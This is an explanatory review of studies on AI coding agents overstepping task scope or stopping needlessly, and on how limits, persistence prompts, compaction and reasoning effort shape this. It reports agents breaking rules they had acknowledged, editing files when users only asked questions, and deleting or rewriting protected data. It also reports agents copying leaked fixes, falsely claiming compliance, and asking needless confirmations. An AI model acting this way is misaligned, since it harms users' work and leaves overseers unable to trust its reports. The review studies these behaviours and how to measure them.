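Training a model to overreach less may make it stop too often. OpenAI designed Astra to collaborate more closely with people, so it is more likely than earlier models to ask a question when the answer could materially change the result. OpenAI acknowledges that Astra may therefore stop when the user expects it to make a reasonable assumption and continue, and publishes prompts to counter this. For example, if a user asks Astra to "fix the login test", it might ask whether to convert the expiry time to local time or the local time to UTC. Either would fix the test, and most users would rather the agent picked one.

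OpenAI also warns that Astra may run broader tests than a small coding change requires, so it isn't more restrained in every respect. The same model can hand control back too early to ask a question, or keep checking for too long if it has none. A developer who knows only that Astra is "better aligned" than Sol would have trouble predicting either behavior.

Companies can easily make agents too cautious when correcting overeagerness, because harmful actions are more visible than needless questions. If an agent deletes the wrong file, the user complains and the case may end up in a system card, but a user who is asked a needless question types "yes" and forgets about it. A company that mostly collects examples of harmful actions will tend to train its next model to ask too many questions.

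Measuring both too much and too little eagerness would help. OpenAI defines needless confirmation as an agent asking for permission when it could already act and neither a policy nor an ambiguity requires it to wait. This definition could serve as a measure. In the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI used it to check whether a monitor could detect the behavior from the model's reasoning. Anthropic tests separately for overeager behavior in computer use and for lazy investigation, so the results would show whether a model had improved on one by getting worse on the other.

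A trained tendency to ask is less disruptive if the harness lets the agent keep working while its question is unanswered, as Codex does. According to OpenAI, if the user doesn't respond, Astra proceeds on a sensible assumption when appropriate but waits if the decision is consequential. An unnecessary question about time zones would then be only a minor inconvenience to the user.

A bad default set in training also takes longer to fix than a bad sentence in a prompt. A developer can delete the sentence in a minute, but the default stays in the model until the company trains and releases another version. Moonshot knew K3 was too proactive when it released the model, and Kimi advises developers who need firm boundaries to add more explicit constraints to the system prompt or the project's instruction file.

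## How reliably written limits keep agents within a task

Moonshot's advice to add explicit constraints helps only if agents obey them. In tests so far, a rule that names the forbidden action usually prevents most cases of it, but not all. Rules are less reliable when the agent comes across them in a document, when other instructions push it to finish, or when a session runs long.

### Removing a statement of scope

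Qu and colleagues measured the effect of written limits by removing them. Their benchmark contains 500 scenarios, and they collected about 7,500 runs from four coding products and six models. Each scenario lists traps, which are unauthorized actions such as deleting the backup in the folder-tidying task. A run counts as overeager if the agent takes at least one of these actions, but not if it only considers doing so.

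To isolate the effect of wording, the researchers ran Claude Code with three models on a separate set of 76 hand-picked scenarios. They gave each scenario two prompts, which differed only in a block of text stating what the user had authorized. The percentages of overeager runs were:

| Model in Claude Code | With the statement | Without it | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.6 | 0.0 | 17.1 | 17.1 |
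| MiniMax-M2.7 | 3.9 | 21.1 | 17.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.9 | 15.8 | 11.9 |

The rise from 0.0% to 17.1% comes from Claude Code running GLM-4.6, which is not an Anthropic model. Thirteen of the 76 scenarios went wrong only when the statement was missing. If the statement had no effect, a change in either direction would be equally likely, and the chance of all 13 going the same way would be 2 × (1/2)^13, or about 1 in 4,000.

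The statement therefore had a real effect, but its size is much less certain. Without the statement, MiniMax-M2.7 overreached in 21.1% of scenarios in one round of testing and 6.6% in another. The effect also nearly disappeared in the 500 main scenarios, which vary the style of the request, the number of files and other features at once. There, Claude Code with GLM-4.6 overreached in 14.4% of scenarios that stated no boundary and 11.8% of those that explicitly put something out of scope, a difference that could easily be chance.

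More than a tenth of the runs with an explicit boundary still counted as overeager, although the scoring software may have misjudged some of them. When people rechecked 50 runs, they cleared 6 of the 25 that the software had flagged.

### Obeying a limit or matching its wording

On one reading of the paired test, stated limits work because they tell the agent what the user would accept, which it didn't know before. Qu and colleagues suspect instead that an agent given a list of permissions stops inferring boundaries and just compares its actions with the text. Such an agent would look careful in the test but could still delete a valuable file that the text didn't mention.

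Which reading is right matters mainly for boundaries the developer didn't think to write down, since a written boundary prevents the mistake either way.

An experiment could test whether agents infer something general from a written limit or only match its wording. Suppose the folder contains two irreplaceable files, a password backup and a set of tax records. One group of agents gets no limits, and another gets a prompt that protects only the password backup. If the second group also deletes the tax records less often than the first, its agents have inferred something general from the rule. A third group should get an irrelevant paragraph of the same length, in case any extra text makes agents more cautious.

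Another way to test a written limit is to reword it. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on multi-stage data analysis projects, did this with an instruction telling agents they could stop when continuing wasn't justified. The paraphrase changed GPT-6 Astra's behavior by nearly the same amount as the original. So Astra wasn't reacting to one particular phrase, although it might still fail to extend a rule to a case the rule doesn't mention.

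### A rule about protected files

Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, tested a written rule in a more natural setting. They cut off 100 real sessions between programmers and Claude Code partway through, then had Kimi K3, GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro take over as the agent for up to three exchanges. Another model played the user and simulated the results of the agent's tool calls.

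In one scenario, the user asked for a feature that required editing a file, and the edit failed because the file was read-only. Without a rule about such files, the agents broke the protection in 87 to 94 of 100 sessions, depending on the model. When the project's instructions included a rule against editing read-only files or changing their permissions, the number of these sessions fell to zero for GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro, and to 13 for Kimi K3.

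Many of the original violations were arguably reasonable. The user had just asked for the change, and a file can be read-only because of a mistake in the project's setup, so an agent with no other information could treat the error as a fault to fix.

The agents' system prompt always included a more general limit, which was to make the smallest change that correctly accomplished the request. This didn't stop them from overriding the protection, while the specific rule completely stopped two of the three models. A developer who wants certain files left alone should therefore say so rather than rely on a general request for restraint.

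Kimi K3 had clearly taken the rule into account in some of the runs where it broke it. In one, it acknowledged the rule as a hard constraint and then looked for a way around it. In another, it tried to override the protection, then reread the rule, left the file alone and put the change in a file it was allowed to edit. Moonshot's advice would have prevented most of these violations by its own model, but 13 would have remained even if the developer had set firm boundaries.

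The rule also made little difference to Kimi K3's overall overeagerness, which a judging model rated from 1 to 10. Its average rose slightly, from 1.78 to 1.89, while Terra's fell from 1.75 to 1.15 and DeepSeek's from 1.79 to 1.26. Kimi K3's average probably rose because its remaining violations now broke a stated rule, which the judging model rates as worse than breaking an unstated one.

### What zero violations in 100 runs can show

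A model with no violations in 100 runs may still break the rule occasionally. If it does so with probability p, and the runs are independent, then:

> chance of no violations in 100 runs = (1 − p)^100

A model that breaks the rule in 3% of runs would pass a 100-run test like Lim and Neo's about one time in twenty (0.97^100 ≈ 4.8%). A model that breaks it in 1% of runs would pass more than a third of the time. By the usual 95% standard, a test with no violations rules out only violation rates above about 3%.

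A company whose agents run into a protected file 1,000 times a week would see 30 violations a week at a 3% rate, so a file that must never change still needs a hard limit. Ruling out rates above 0.3% would take about 1,000 runs without a violation. Kimi K3's 13 violations also give only a rough estimate, consistent with a true rate between about 8% and 21%.

The study has other limits. No real computer was involved, and each model had only one attempt per session. DeepSeek V4 Flash played the user and also judged the results, which could favor or penalize its relative, DeepSeek V4 Pro. All the sessions came from Claude Code, but Lim and Neo tested no Claude model.

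A person also rechecked ten of the protected-file runs without seeing the judge's verdicts. Two didn't contain enough evidence to decide, and the person agreed with the judge on the other eight. This agreement is reassuring, but eight runs are too few to reveal a small error rate.

On the other hand, there is less reason than with many results to worry that the models behaved better because they suspected a test. A judging model couldn't reliably tell the continued sessions from real ones, and agents expressed even a possible suspicion in only 5 of 900 runs.

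### When users only ask questions

In another of Lim and Neo's scenarios, the user asked only "how" and "why" questions and never requested a change. Kimi K3 created, edited or deleted files in 31 of 100 sessions, DeepSeek V4 Pro in 15 and GPT-5.6 Terra in 6. In one session, the user asked Kimi K3 why it had chosen to let a failure pass silently, and whether another part of the design would create duplicate tasks. Kimi K3 agreed with both criticisms and edited three files.

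The person who rechecked ten of these verdicts agreed with the judge on seven. In the other three runs, the agent had changed only comments or documents, which the judge's written definition counted but the person did not. By the person's more lenient standard, only a little over half of the flagged runs would qualify, though ten runs are too few for a precise estimate.

Either way, the login test illustrates this overreach, which the agents' general instruction to make the smallest change didn't prevent. The obvious remedy is a rule to answer "why" questions with an explanation and no edits. Lim and Neo didn't test such a rule, so its effect on Kimi K3 is unknown.

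### What a scope instruction costs

A limit could also stop an agent from doing work the user wants. Anthropic found that its scope instruction for Fable 5.1 substantially cut unrequested additions without a measurable loss of requested work, but it gives no figures for either result and doesn't say how many tasks it used. A small test can easily miss a real loss. If Fable 5.1 completed 80 of 100 tasks without the instruction and 75 with it, the difference could be chance, and a tester could fairly report no measurable loss. Anthropic's claim is still plausible, since the instruction ends with a reminder to implement everything the user asked for.

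Other wording has made an agent less likely to continue when it should. In *DMAIC-Bench*, some projects should go ahead to the next stage and others should stop. When the researchers told GPT-6 Astra that a justified stop counted as completing the task, it stopped in 79% of the cases that called for stopping, up from 23%, but continued in only 67% of the others, down from 82%. That trade is worthwhile if a wrong continuation does more harm than a needless stop, as it usually would with payments, but not for an agent that only reads files.

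The loss of correct continuations also varies by model. A version that only stated the conditions for moving on raised a DeepSeek model's correct stops by 25 points, to 44%, while barely reducing its correct continuations. The same version reduced Astra's correct continuations even more than permission to stop did.

### Differences between products

The product a model runs in can affect how much it overreaches as much as any sentence in the prompt. In the 500 main scenarios, Qu and colleagues found rates of overeager behavior of 5.4 to 27.7% in Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI, depending on the model. In OpenHands, an open-source coding agent, the rates were 0.2 to 4.5%. OpenHands also completed slightly more tasks than the other three, so its lower rates didn't come from leaving more tasks unfinished.

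Qu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SNARE*, ran a second test with the same four products and got a very different ranking. These are the percentages of overeager runs for one model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, in both tests:

| Product | *Overeager Coding Agents* | *SNARE* |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 27.7 | 19.6 |
| Gemini CLI | 10.4 | 11.0 |
| Codex | 5.4 | 11.2 |
| OpenHands | 1.1 | 42.8 |

OpenHands ranked best on the first test and worst on the second, probably because the scoring differed. The first test counted only the traps that its designers had listed. The second also counted a run as overeager if the agent added or deleted any file that the scenario hadn't provided for, even if the user wouldn't have minded. A product that leaves temporary files behind would therefore do much worse on the second test.

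Qu and colleagues attribute OpenHands's low rates to its design, which has the agent ask before continuing. That explanation is also doubtful, because they had switched off confirmation requests in all four products. It may still be partly right, since the agent could ask in an ordinary message. Neither study is a good basis for calling one product safer than another.

The studies agree that the product matters a lot. In *SNARE*, agents overreached in 19.5% of 10,000 runs across 20 combinations of product and model, with rates from 4.8% to 57.2%. The choice of product accounted for 56% of the explained variation, the choice of model for 21%, and particular pairings for the rest. A developer who has tested a limit with Sonnet 4.6 in one product should test it again before relying on it in another.

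The testing software steered runs toward the scenarios that most often caused trouble. It also added pressure, such as a message that a demo was five minutes away, so the 19.5% isn't an estimate of how often agents overreach in daily use.

In 26 scenarios, at least 80% of the combinations tested overreached. Seven of these scenarios explicitly prohibited the action in question and six explicitly permitted it, yet agents were counted as overeager in both groups. The rule about added and deleted files may explain many of these cases. If so, they are weak evidence about whether agents obey prohibitions.

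### Instructions to keep going

Developers who add a limit often also add a persistence prompt, and the two can conflict. *Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tested this conflict with 12 open-weight models in 97 office scenarios. In each, the user hands over a task and leaves, and the agent can't finish without breaking a rule. For example, a payment needs two signatures and has only one. The agent should do as much as the rule allows, then stop and report.

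Half the runs included instructions to see the task through, plus up to six automatic reminders if the agent stopped early. The researchers also varied where the agent found the rule. On average, the models broke it this often:

| Where the rule appeared | Without persistence instructions | With them |
|---|---|---|
| In the user's request | 4.7% | 8.5% |
| In an internal document | 32.2% | 43.6% |

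Where a rule appeared affected whether the models followed it more than pressure to finish did. Even without that pressure, they broke a rule in a document nearly seven times as often as the same rule from the user. When agents were instructed to persist, they had been shown the rule before using any work tool in 98.3% of these violations, and in 87 of 98 sampled cases they had written it down in their reasoning.

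Training may contribute to this. AI developers teach models to give users' instructions more weight than text in documents, partly so that a malicious web page can't take control of an agent. In these scenarios, the company's own safety procedure was the text with less authority.

Half of the additional violations happened before the agent received any reminder, so the opening instructions were enough to cause them. With persistence instructions, GLM 5.3 broke 1.0% of the rules in documents, while gpt-oss-120b broke 89.7%.

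*Don't Leave the Task Unfinished* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) reports a smaller experiment with one commercial and three open-weight models, using three tasks that the agents couldn't complete within the rules. Instructions to persist doubled the violation rate across the four models, from 29.2% to 58.3%. The commercial model had no violations in 48 runs without these instructions and 13 in 48 runs with them, so a model that follows the rules under one prompt may break them under another.

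These results are worst cases, because most tasks can be finished within the rules and the wording in both tests made no exception for risky actions. Anthropic's prompt for long tasks includes an instruction to stop for destructive actions and real changes of scope. That should help, but neither experiment tested an exception like it.

The same experiment tested two remedies. In one, a simulated user regularly asked the agent whether it was confident in what it had just done, and why, without mentioning the rule. Violations by the open-weight models fell from 68.8% to 41.7%. In the other, the user said "I trust you" and told the agent to keep going, and violations fell only to 65.3%.

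The other remedy, which did not involve a user, was to tell three of the models to keep notes on what they were doing and what each decision was based on. This reduced violations from 51.4% to 35.4%. One model, gpt-oss-20b, broke the rules just as often as before, even though it wrote the notes in every run.

Developers also can't rely on an agent to report that it broke a rule. Lee and colleagues had a judging model read the final reports from a sample of violations in *Unfinished-Bench*. Gemma 4 26B falsely claimed compliance in 12 of 20 reports, and Qwen 3.8 27B in none of 10. Teams should check the record of tool calls to see whether a limit holds.

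### Limits that fade during a long session

An instruction can lose its effect while it is still in the prompt. *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (2026) compares rules that require something, such as a status line in every reply, with rules that forbid something. In the worst case, Mistral Large 3 obeyed the prohibitions 73% of the time at turn 5 of a conversation, 33% at turn 16 and 20% at turn 25. Its compliance with the requirements stayed at 100%.

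One likely reason is that each status line stays in the conversation as an example of following the rule, while obeying a prohibition leaves no such example. Most limits on scope are prohibitions, so their effect fades. A developer might prevent this by pairing a prohibition with a visible task, as the login prompt does when it tells the agent to list other problems at the end of its reply instead of fixing them.

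Coding agents show a milder decline. *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026) found that the odds of following a rule fell by about 5.6% on average with each function the agent wrote. The decline was uneven, and agents that had skipped the rule once often followed it again later. At the average rate, an agent that started at 90% compliance would be at about 83% ten functions later.

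*Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes the same problem in one coding agent. Instructions at the start of a long conversation lost influence as recent messages piled up, and the agent stopped early or kept exploring. The developers responded by inserting short reminders when they became relevant, which worked noticeably better as user messages than as system messages.

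Limits can also disappear from the prompt altogether. When a conversation nearly fills the model's context window, the harness has the model write a summary, discards the original and continues from the summary. This is called compaction. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, examined 44 real coding sessions in which it had happened. They listed 269 requirements that users had stated beforehand and checked which ones the next summary left out:

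| Kind of requirement | Missing from the summary |
|---|---|
| Features to build | 6.2% |
| How the agent should work | 35.9% |
| What the agent should leave alone | 36.8% |
| All requirements | 19% |

A model writing a summary probably concentrates on what it needs to continue. It has to remember which feature it is building, but it can keep working after forgetting that the user told it to leave the payment code alone. If the summary omits the feature, the agent can often work it out from its own files, but a prohibition that the user typed once may not be recorded anywhere else.

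The losses add up because each new summary builds on the last. In a set of long programming tasks with three rules against cheating, an average of 0.9 rules were missing after the first compaction, 1.9 after the tenth and nearly 2.7 after the thirtieth. Models again differed widely, with a typical summary lacking 2.7 of the three rules for GPT-5.3-Codex and 0.5 for Claude Opus 4.6. Newer models may write better summaries than these two, but the problem probably remains. In *CompAct-Bench* (2026), which measures whether agents can still finish a task after compaction, the best model, Claude Opus 5, scored only 68.5%.

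In Salle and colleagues' programming tasks, the cheating started before the first compaction, so forgetting the rules can't have caused it to start. *The Missing Boundary* (2026) tests the effect of losing the rules more directly by giving agents a legitimate task with an opportunity to overstep. No agent overstepped with the full conversation or with a summary that kept the limits, but agents overstepped in 87% of runs when the summary omitted the limits. This suggests that compaction is safe enough if the summary keeps the limits.

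Anthropic recommends telling Fable 5.1 exactly what its summaries must keep, including anything the user has ruled out or set as a boundary. That may not be enough for every model. In the programming tasks, Salle and colleagues used a summary prompt that also told models to include constraints that should persist, but the models still dropped many of them.

A system prompt is a safer place for a lasting limit, because the harness in those tasks carried it over unchanged at each compaction. If the user adds a limit partway through, such as "leave the password-reset code alone" an hour into the login work, the harness could store that sentence and put it back into the prompt after every summary. Saving it in a project document for the agent to look up would protect it less, since the agents in *Unfinished-Bench* broke rules in documents far more often than rules in the request.

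## Whether more reasoning effort makes agents explore and change more

Written limits sometimes fail, so a developer might lower the reasoning effort instead, hoping the agent will change less. There is fairly good evidence that agents read, search and check their work more at higher effort. The evidence that they also change more than the user asked is thin, and the few controlled measurements conflict on whether higher effort leads to more or fewer unrequested changes.

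### What Anthropic reports about its models

Anthropic's prompting guides describe how several Claude models behave at different effort levels:

| Model | Effort | Reported behavior |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | higher | explores much more before it starts work |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | lower | does what the user asked and no more |
| Claude Fable 5 | higher | gathers more context than routine work needs, often verifies very well, may tidy code unasked |
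| Claude Fable 5.1 | low | searches less than Fable 5 and answers from memory more often |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | low | more often skips a search, skips a check or stops early when its prompt is long |
| Claude Opus 5 | lower | replies don't reliably get shorter |

Only the rows for Opus 4.7 and Fable 5 concern unrequested work. To limit Fable 5's tidying, Anthropic recommends telling the model, among other things, that a bug fix doesn't need surrounding cleanup. The rows for Fable 5.1 and Haiku 5.5 describe agents that do too little. Anthropic suggests raising Fable 5.1's effort only on turns that need a search, or telling the model to look up any name it doesn't confidently recognize.

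The Opus 5 row shows that the output a user sees can be a misleading measure of effort. A long reply doesn't mean the agent worked hard, and Fable 5.1 writes fewer progress updates at higher effort.

These descriptions don't include rates, so we can't tell from them how large the effects are. At high effort, Fable 5 might tidy code unasked in 1% of tasks or in 30%.

### Reading and searching

Badertdinov and Golubev (2026), in *Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories*, provide the clearest measurement. They compared 880 runs of Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code, covering 110 Python tasks at four effort levels, and sorted the tool calls by type. These are the averages per run at three of the levels:

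| | Low | Medium | Xhigh |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tool calls | 31.3 | 35.5 | 54.4 |
| Exploring and reading | 14.4 | 17.8 | 27.1 |
| Editing files | 5.4 | 6.1 | 8.3 |
| Running tests | 4.7 | 4.5 | 5.4 |
| Runs that reviewed the changes after the last edit | 12.7% | 24.1% | 66.8% |

Exploring and reading calls nearly doubled from low to xhigh effort and accounted for 55% of the additional calls. GPT-5.5's tool calls rose similarly in another harness, from 24.2 at medium to 43.4 at xhigh.

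Higher effort can also change what an agent looks for. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (Sun, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on four benchmarks. In one, a set of software problems called SWE-Bench Pro, the project's stored history could contain the official fix. GPT-5.6 Sol read that fix on 15.9% of tasks at low effort and 75.0% at xhigh. When the researchers removed the history and restricted internet access, Sol still tried to find answers online on 9.1% of tasks at low and 68.2% at xhigh. Its success rate at xhigh fell from 77.3% to 59.1%, so some of the apparent benefit of high effort had come from copying.

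However, more effort doesn't always mean more tool calls. On tasks that GPT-5.6 Luna solved at every effort level, it averaged 21.5 model calls with reasoning off and 5.4 at low effort. An agent that can't reason before acting probably has to rely on trial and error.

The size of the effect also depends on the model. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026) tested Claude models on reviewing software changes. Haiku's median number of tool calls rose from 4 at medium effort to 7.5 at high, while Opus's stayed the same.

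### Checking the work

Opus 4.8 checked its work more at higher effort, mostly by reviewing its changes after the last edit. It did this in two-thirds of runs at xhigh, compared with one in eight at low. It ran only slightly more tests, and that increase could be chance. Rereading its own changes gives an agent an opportunity to notice an edit that nobody requested.

Sun and colleagues had a model label the steps in a sample of runs. On a version of SWE-Bench Pro without the leaked fixes, all eight models verified more at their highest effort level than at their lowest, both on tasks they passed and on tasks they failed at both levels. The extra checking therefore often didn't change the result.

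*How Do AI Agents Waste Your Money?* (2026) found that as effort rises, an agent can use a smaller share of its reasoning to draw conclusions from information it already has, and a larger share to find and interpret new information, check its work and recover from errors.

Checking can be very useful when defects are easy to find. In *Reasoning effort, not tool access, buys first-try reliability in agentic code generation* (2026), Opus 4.7 produced a perfect program on the first try in 5 of 18 runs at high effort and 16 of 18 at xhigh. Most of the failures at high effort were in installing or starting the program, and the agent could have caught them by trying those steps first. The study was observational and covered one kind of job, but a difference that large is unlikely to be chance.

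At low effort, an agent may approve something it hasn't examined. Some of the code reviewers approved a change at low effort after almost no checking, and Anthropic reports similar behavior in Haiku 5.5.

### Overthinking and the highest effort levels

*The Danger of Overthinking* (Cuadron and colleagues, 2025) examined 4,018 agent runs on software problems and scored each for overthinking, meaning how strongly the agent favored its own reasoning over interacting with its environment. Some agents planned at length without acting, some issued several actions without waiting for the results, and others gave up because they predicted failure, without testing that prediction. Runs with higher overthinking scores tended to do worse.

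Later agents, by contrast, use much of the additional effort to read files and check results. They can still waste effort on tasks they could solve at low effort. On SWE-Bench Pro tasks that GPT-5.6 Sol solved at every effort level, Sun and colleagues found that going from low to xhigh raised the average number of model calls from 14.7 to 28.4 and the cost from $0.27 to $1.24.

Agents sometimes fail at higher effort on tasks they solved at lower effort. Sol solved 76 of Terminal-Bench's 89 command-line tasks at high effort and 73 at xhigh, failing eight it had solved at high and solving five it had failed. These failures don't show that thinking longer made Sol worse, because each task ran only once per level, and when the researchers repeated runs on another benchmark, such reversals happened about as often as chance would produce them.

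The evidence that more reasoning hurts performance is stronger on some individual tasks. *Parthenon Law* (2026) tested agents on ten legal tasks with 545 grading criteria. GPT-5.5 improved from medium to high effort but got worse at xhigh. Compared with medium, Claude Sonnet 4.6 did worse at high and slightly better at max. On a few tasks, accuracy at the top setting was less than half what it was at medium, because the extra reasoning made the agent more committed to a wrong approach. Ten tasks are too few for the averages to establish which level is best.

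Anthropic more often says that extra effort brings diminishing returns than that it makes results worse. *Best practices for using Claude Opus 4.7 with Claude Code* (2026) warns that max effort brings smaller gains on hard problems and is more prone to overthinking. Anthropic says this overthinking can be a problem for simpler work and for some tasks that require output in a fixed format.

GPT-6 Astra scored lower at max effort (98.6%) than at high (99.9%) on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games whose rules and goals the agent has to work out. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* confirms both scores, but they come from only one of the two harnesses that ARC Prize used. The standard harness lets the model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The other, Provider Adapter, also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests.

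| Effort | Standard: score | Standard: cost | Provider Adapter: score | Provider Adapter: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 35.2% | $49,791 | 96.7% | $23,457 |
| low | 17.5% | $38,166 | 98.0% | $21,298 |
| medium | 38.6% | $48,090 | 98.4% | $19,285 |
| high | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 |
| xhigh | 59.3% | $37,317 | 98.4% | $18,147 |
| max | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 |

With Provider Adapter, every effort level from low to max scored between 98.0% and 99.9%. Scores this high leave almost no room for improvement, and a gap of 1.3 points is weak evidence that max effort lowered performance. With the standard harness, where the games were still difficult for Astra, max effort scored highest.

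Max effort also cost the least in both harnesses. Perhaps Astra needed fewer moves when it planned each one more carefully, so higher effort doesn't necessarily make the whole run longer or more expensive.

### Changing more than the user asked

Opus 4.8 made about three more file edits per run at xhigh effort than at low, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. But Badertdinov and Golubev counted edits without judging whether the user would have wanted them. An agent raises the count whether it corrects its own typo, writes a temporary script or replaces a date library. As a share of the agent's actions, edits fell from 19.9% to 15.4%, because reading grew faster.

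Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026), in *When Models Edit Too Much*, measured unnecessary changes more directly. They took 400 short Python functions, planted one or two small bugs in each, and asked models to fix them. Because they had planted the bugs, they had the smallest correct repair for comparison:

> excess = distance from faulty code to the model's version − distance from faulty code to the known repair

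Each distance is the number of code tokens inserted, deleted or replaced, divided by the length of the longer version. An excess of 0 means the model changed as much as the known repair did. These are the averages for successful repairs, with reasoning off or at its minimum and with high reasoning:

| Model | Little or no reasoning | High reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.397 | 0.438 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.327 | 0.395 |
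| GPT-5.5 | 0.299 | 0.299 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.079 | 0.060 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.070 | 0.075 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.101 | 0.094 |
| Grok 4.3 | 0.115 | 0.097 |

Some models made larger repairs with reasoning, and others made smaller ones. The choice of model mattered far more, since GPT-5.5's repairs had about four times the excess of Opus 4.7's with or without reasoning. However, each model saw one function and replied once, without tools, so it could not explore or change other files, which is the main worry with an agent.

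The closest test of unrequested changes by agents comes from Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act*. They gave agents 200 bug reports for bugs that somebody had already fixed. The right response was to leave the working code alone, although agents could edit tests and documentation. GPT-5.4 mini did this in the following share of cases:

| Effort | Left the code alone |
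|---|---|
| low | 61.5% |
| medium | 63.3% |
| high | 64.3% |
| xhigh | 65.8% |

The agent showed slightly more restraint at higher effort, but the difference isn't statistically significant. If low and xhigh are treated as separate samples, the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 5 points in favor of low to 14 points in favor of xhigh. What appears to be the same setup at xhigh scored 60.5% in the paper's main experiment, so repeating the test changed the score more than changing the effort did. The test also covered only one small model and one kind of mistake.

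Prompts that make a model think more offer indirect evidence. Weinberger and Hozez (2026), in *Prompt-Induced Waste in Coding Agents*, tried 18 versions of the user's instructions on 24 coding tasks. Asking for deeper thought raised the amount of reasoning by 1.6 to 2.2 times, but only wording that expanded the scope consistently produced larger code changes. Asking for several approaches roughly tripled scope violations on easy tasks, but it also gave the agents more work, so the violations can't be attributed to longer thinking alone.

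Sun and colleagues describe a case of overreach in which GLM-5.2 had to clean up a software project. At maximum effort, it rewrote the project's history and removed a saved version that it had to keep. It passed at a lower effort level, even though it checked its work less. A single run isn't enough to show that the effort level caused the failure.

OpenAI suspects that persistence at the highest effort levels contributes to GPT-5.6 Sol's overreach. But OpenAI's results for refusals and access barriers come only from the highest level, so they can't show whether lower effort would have helped.

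### Why thinking could push in either direction

An agent that thinks longer may find more things to fix. It may also realize that some of them are none of its business. A simple formula keeps these two effects apart:

> unrequested changes = extra problems found × share the agent fixes without asking

Suppose the user writes "fix the login test". At low effort, the agent reads little beyond the login module and notices one extra problem, the outdated date library. At high effort it reads more and also finds the time-zone mistake in the password-reset code, an untidy settings file and a function without tests. With invented shares, the results might be:

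| Agent | Extra problems found | Share fixed | Unrequested changes per run | Login test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low effort | 1 | 50% | 0.5 | passes |
| High effort, equally ready to fix things | 4 | 50% | 2.0 | passes |
| High effort, more careful about scope | 4 | 10% | 0.4 | passes |

Higher effort could therefore quadruple unrequested changes or slightly reduce them. The two effects could also cancel out, which would look the same as effort having no influence. Gloaguen and colleagues' nearly flat result fits either explanation.

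Given the measurements of reading, agents probably find more problems at higher effort. It is much less certain that they fix a smaller share of them. Reviewing the changes more often should help, but noticing that a change is unnecessary doesn't always prevent it. Gloaguen and colleagues found that agents sometimes edited the code even after realizing that the bug was already fixed.

Training gives little reason to expect the share to fall on its own. According to Sun and colleagues, Thinking Machines Lab trained its model Inkling with an adjustable effort value and a penalty for each token. Moonshot penalized Kimi K3 for exceeding a token budget that included its thinking and the contents of its tool calls. Both methods, like the scoring formula used earlier to explain effort levels, discourage long runs but don't specifically penalize unrequested edits.

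### What a success score leaves out

All three agents in the login example pass the test, so they would score equally in a sweep that measures only success. Also measuring cost and tool calls would distinguish the low-effort agent from the two high-effort ones, but it might not distinguish those two from each other. They read the same files, and the careful one may use as many tokens deciding what to leave alone as the other uses making changes.

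Scores are even less likely to reveal extra work when the tasks are easy. In *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026), Claude Opus 5 got full marks at all five effort levels on two software-rebuilding tasks. On one of them, it took 9 turns at low effort and 18 at medium, and the cost rose from $1.00 to $1.85.

*Choosing Coding-Agent Benchmarks for Practice* (2026) offers measures that a team could add to its sweep. One compares the size of the agent's change with that of a reference fix:

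> patch scope = log₁₀(files the agent changed ÷ files the reference fix changed)

The same calculation works for changed lines and functions. For "fix the login test", the reference fix changes one file. An agent that changes one file scores 0, and one that changes four scores about 0.6. For the original question, "why does the login test fail?", the reference fix is empty and the ratio would require dividing by zero, so the team should count changed files instead. The paper measures exploration separately, by dividing the number of files the agent read or edited by the number in its final change.

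These measures only flag suspicious runs, since two changes of the same size can affect different files, and a larger change may be necessary. To tell the two high-effort agents apart, a reviewer should also count the extra problems each found, including those it mentioned in its reply but didn't fix. If both found four and one fixed two of them, the team needs to change how that agent handles extra problems rather than reduce how much it reads.

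### Using effort in place of a scope instruction

Lower effort can't replace a scope instruction. In Gloaguen and colleagues' test, the rate at which GPT-5.4 mini left the code alone differed by about 4 percentage points between the lowest and highest effort levels. The rate rose by 28 points, from 60.5% to 88.5%, when the prompt told the model to reproduce the bug first and said that making no change was acceptable. The instruction to reproduce the bug, on its own, lowered the rate to 47.5%, so the improvement depended on the permission to leave the code alone.

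Zhu and colleagues also found that an instruction had a more consistent effect on excess than changing the amount of reasoning. Asking models to keep as much of the original code as possible reduced the average excess from 0.195 to 0.131, and lowered it in all 50 model settings they tried. For GPT-5 with high reasoning, the excess fell from 0.438 to 0.228. With the request, the models also fixed slightly more bugs.

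Instructions can also make an agent do too little. Gloaguen and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 mini bugs that somebody had fixed only partly or wrongly, so the code still needed changes. The model left the code alone in 77.3% of cases without the permission and 93.6% with it. This is a good reason to keep the reminder about complete work at the end of Anthropic's scope instruction.

Lowering the effort reduces useful reading and checking along with any unrequested edits. At low effort, an agent working on the login test might skip the rerun in UTC and report a cause it hasn't confirmed. It might also make the test pass by changing the time zone of the shared test machine, which takes one command and little thought.

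Low effort is still worth using when it is enough. Sun and colleagues tested a policy of starting at the lowest level and retrying at the highest only if a check found that the first attempt failed. For every model and benchmark, this policy succeeded at least as often as always using the highest level, and it usually cost less. Some of that advantage comes from the second attempt. The policy also depends on the check, and a check that looked only at the login test would accept the agent that changed the time zone.

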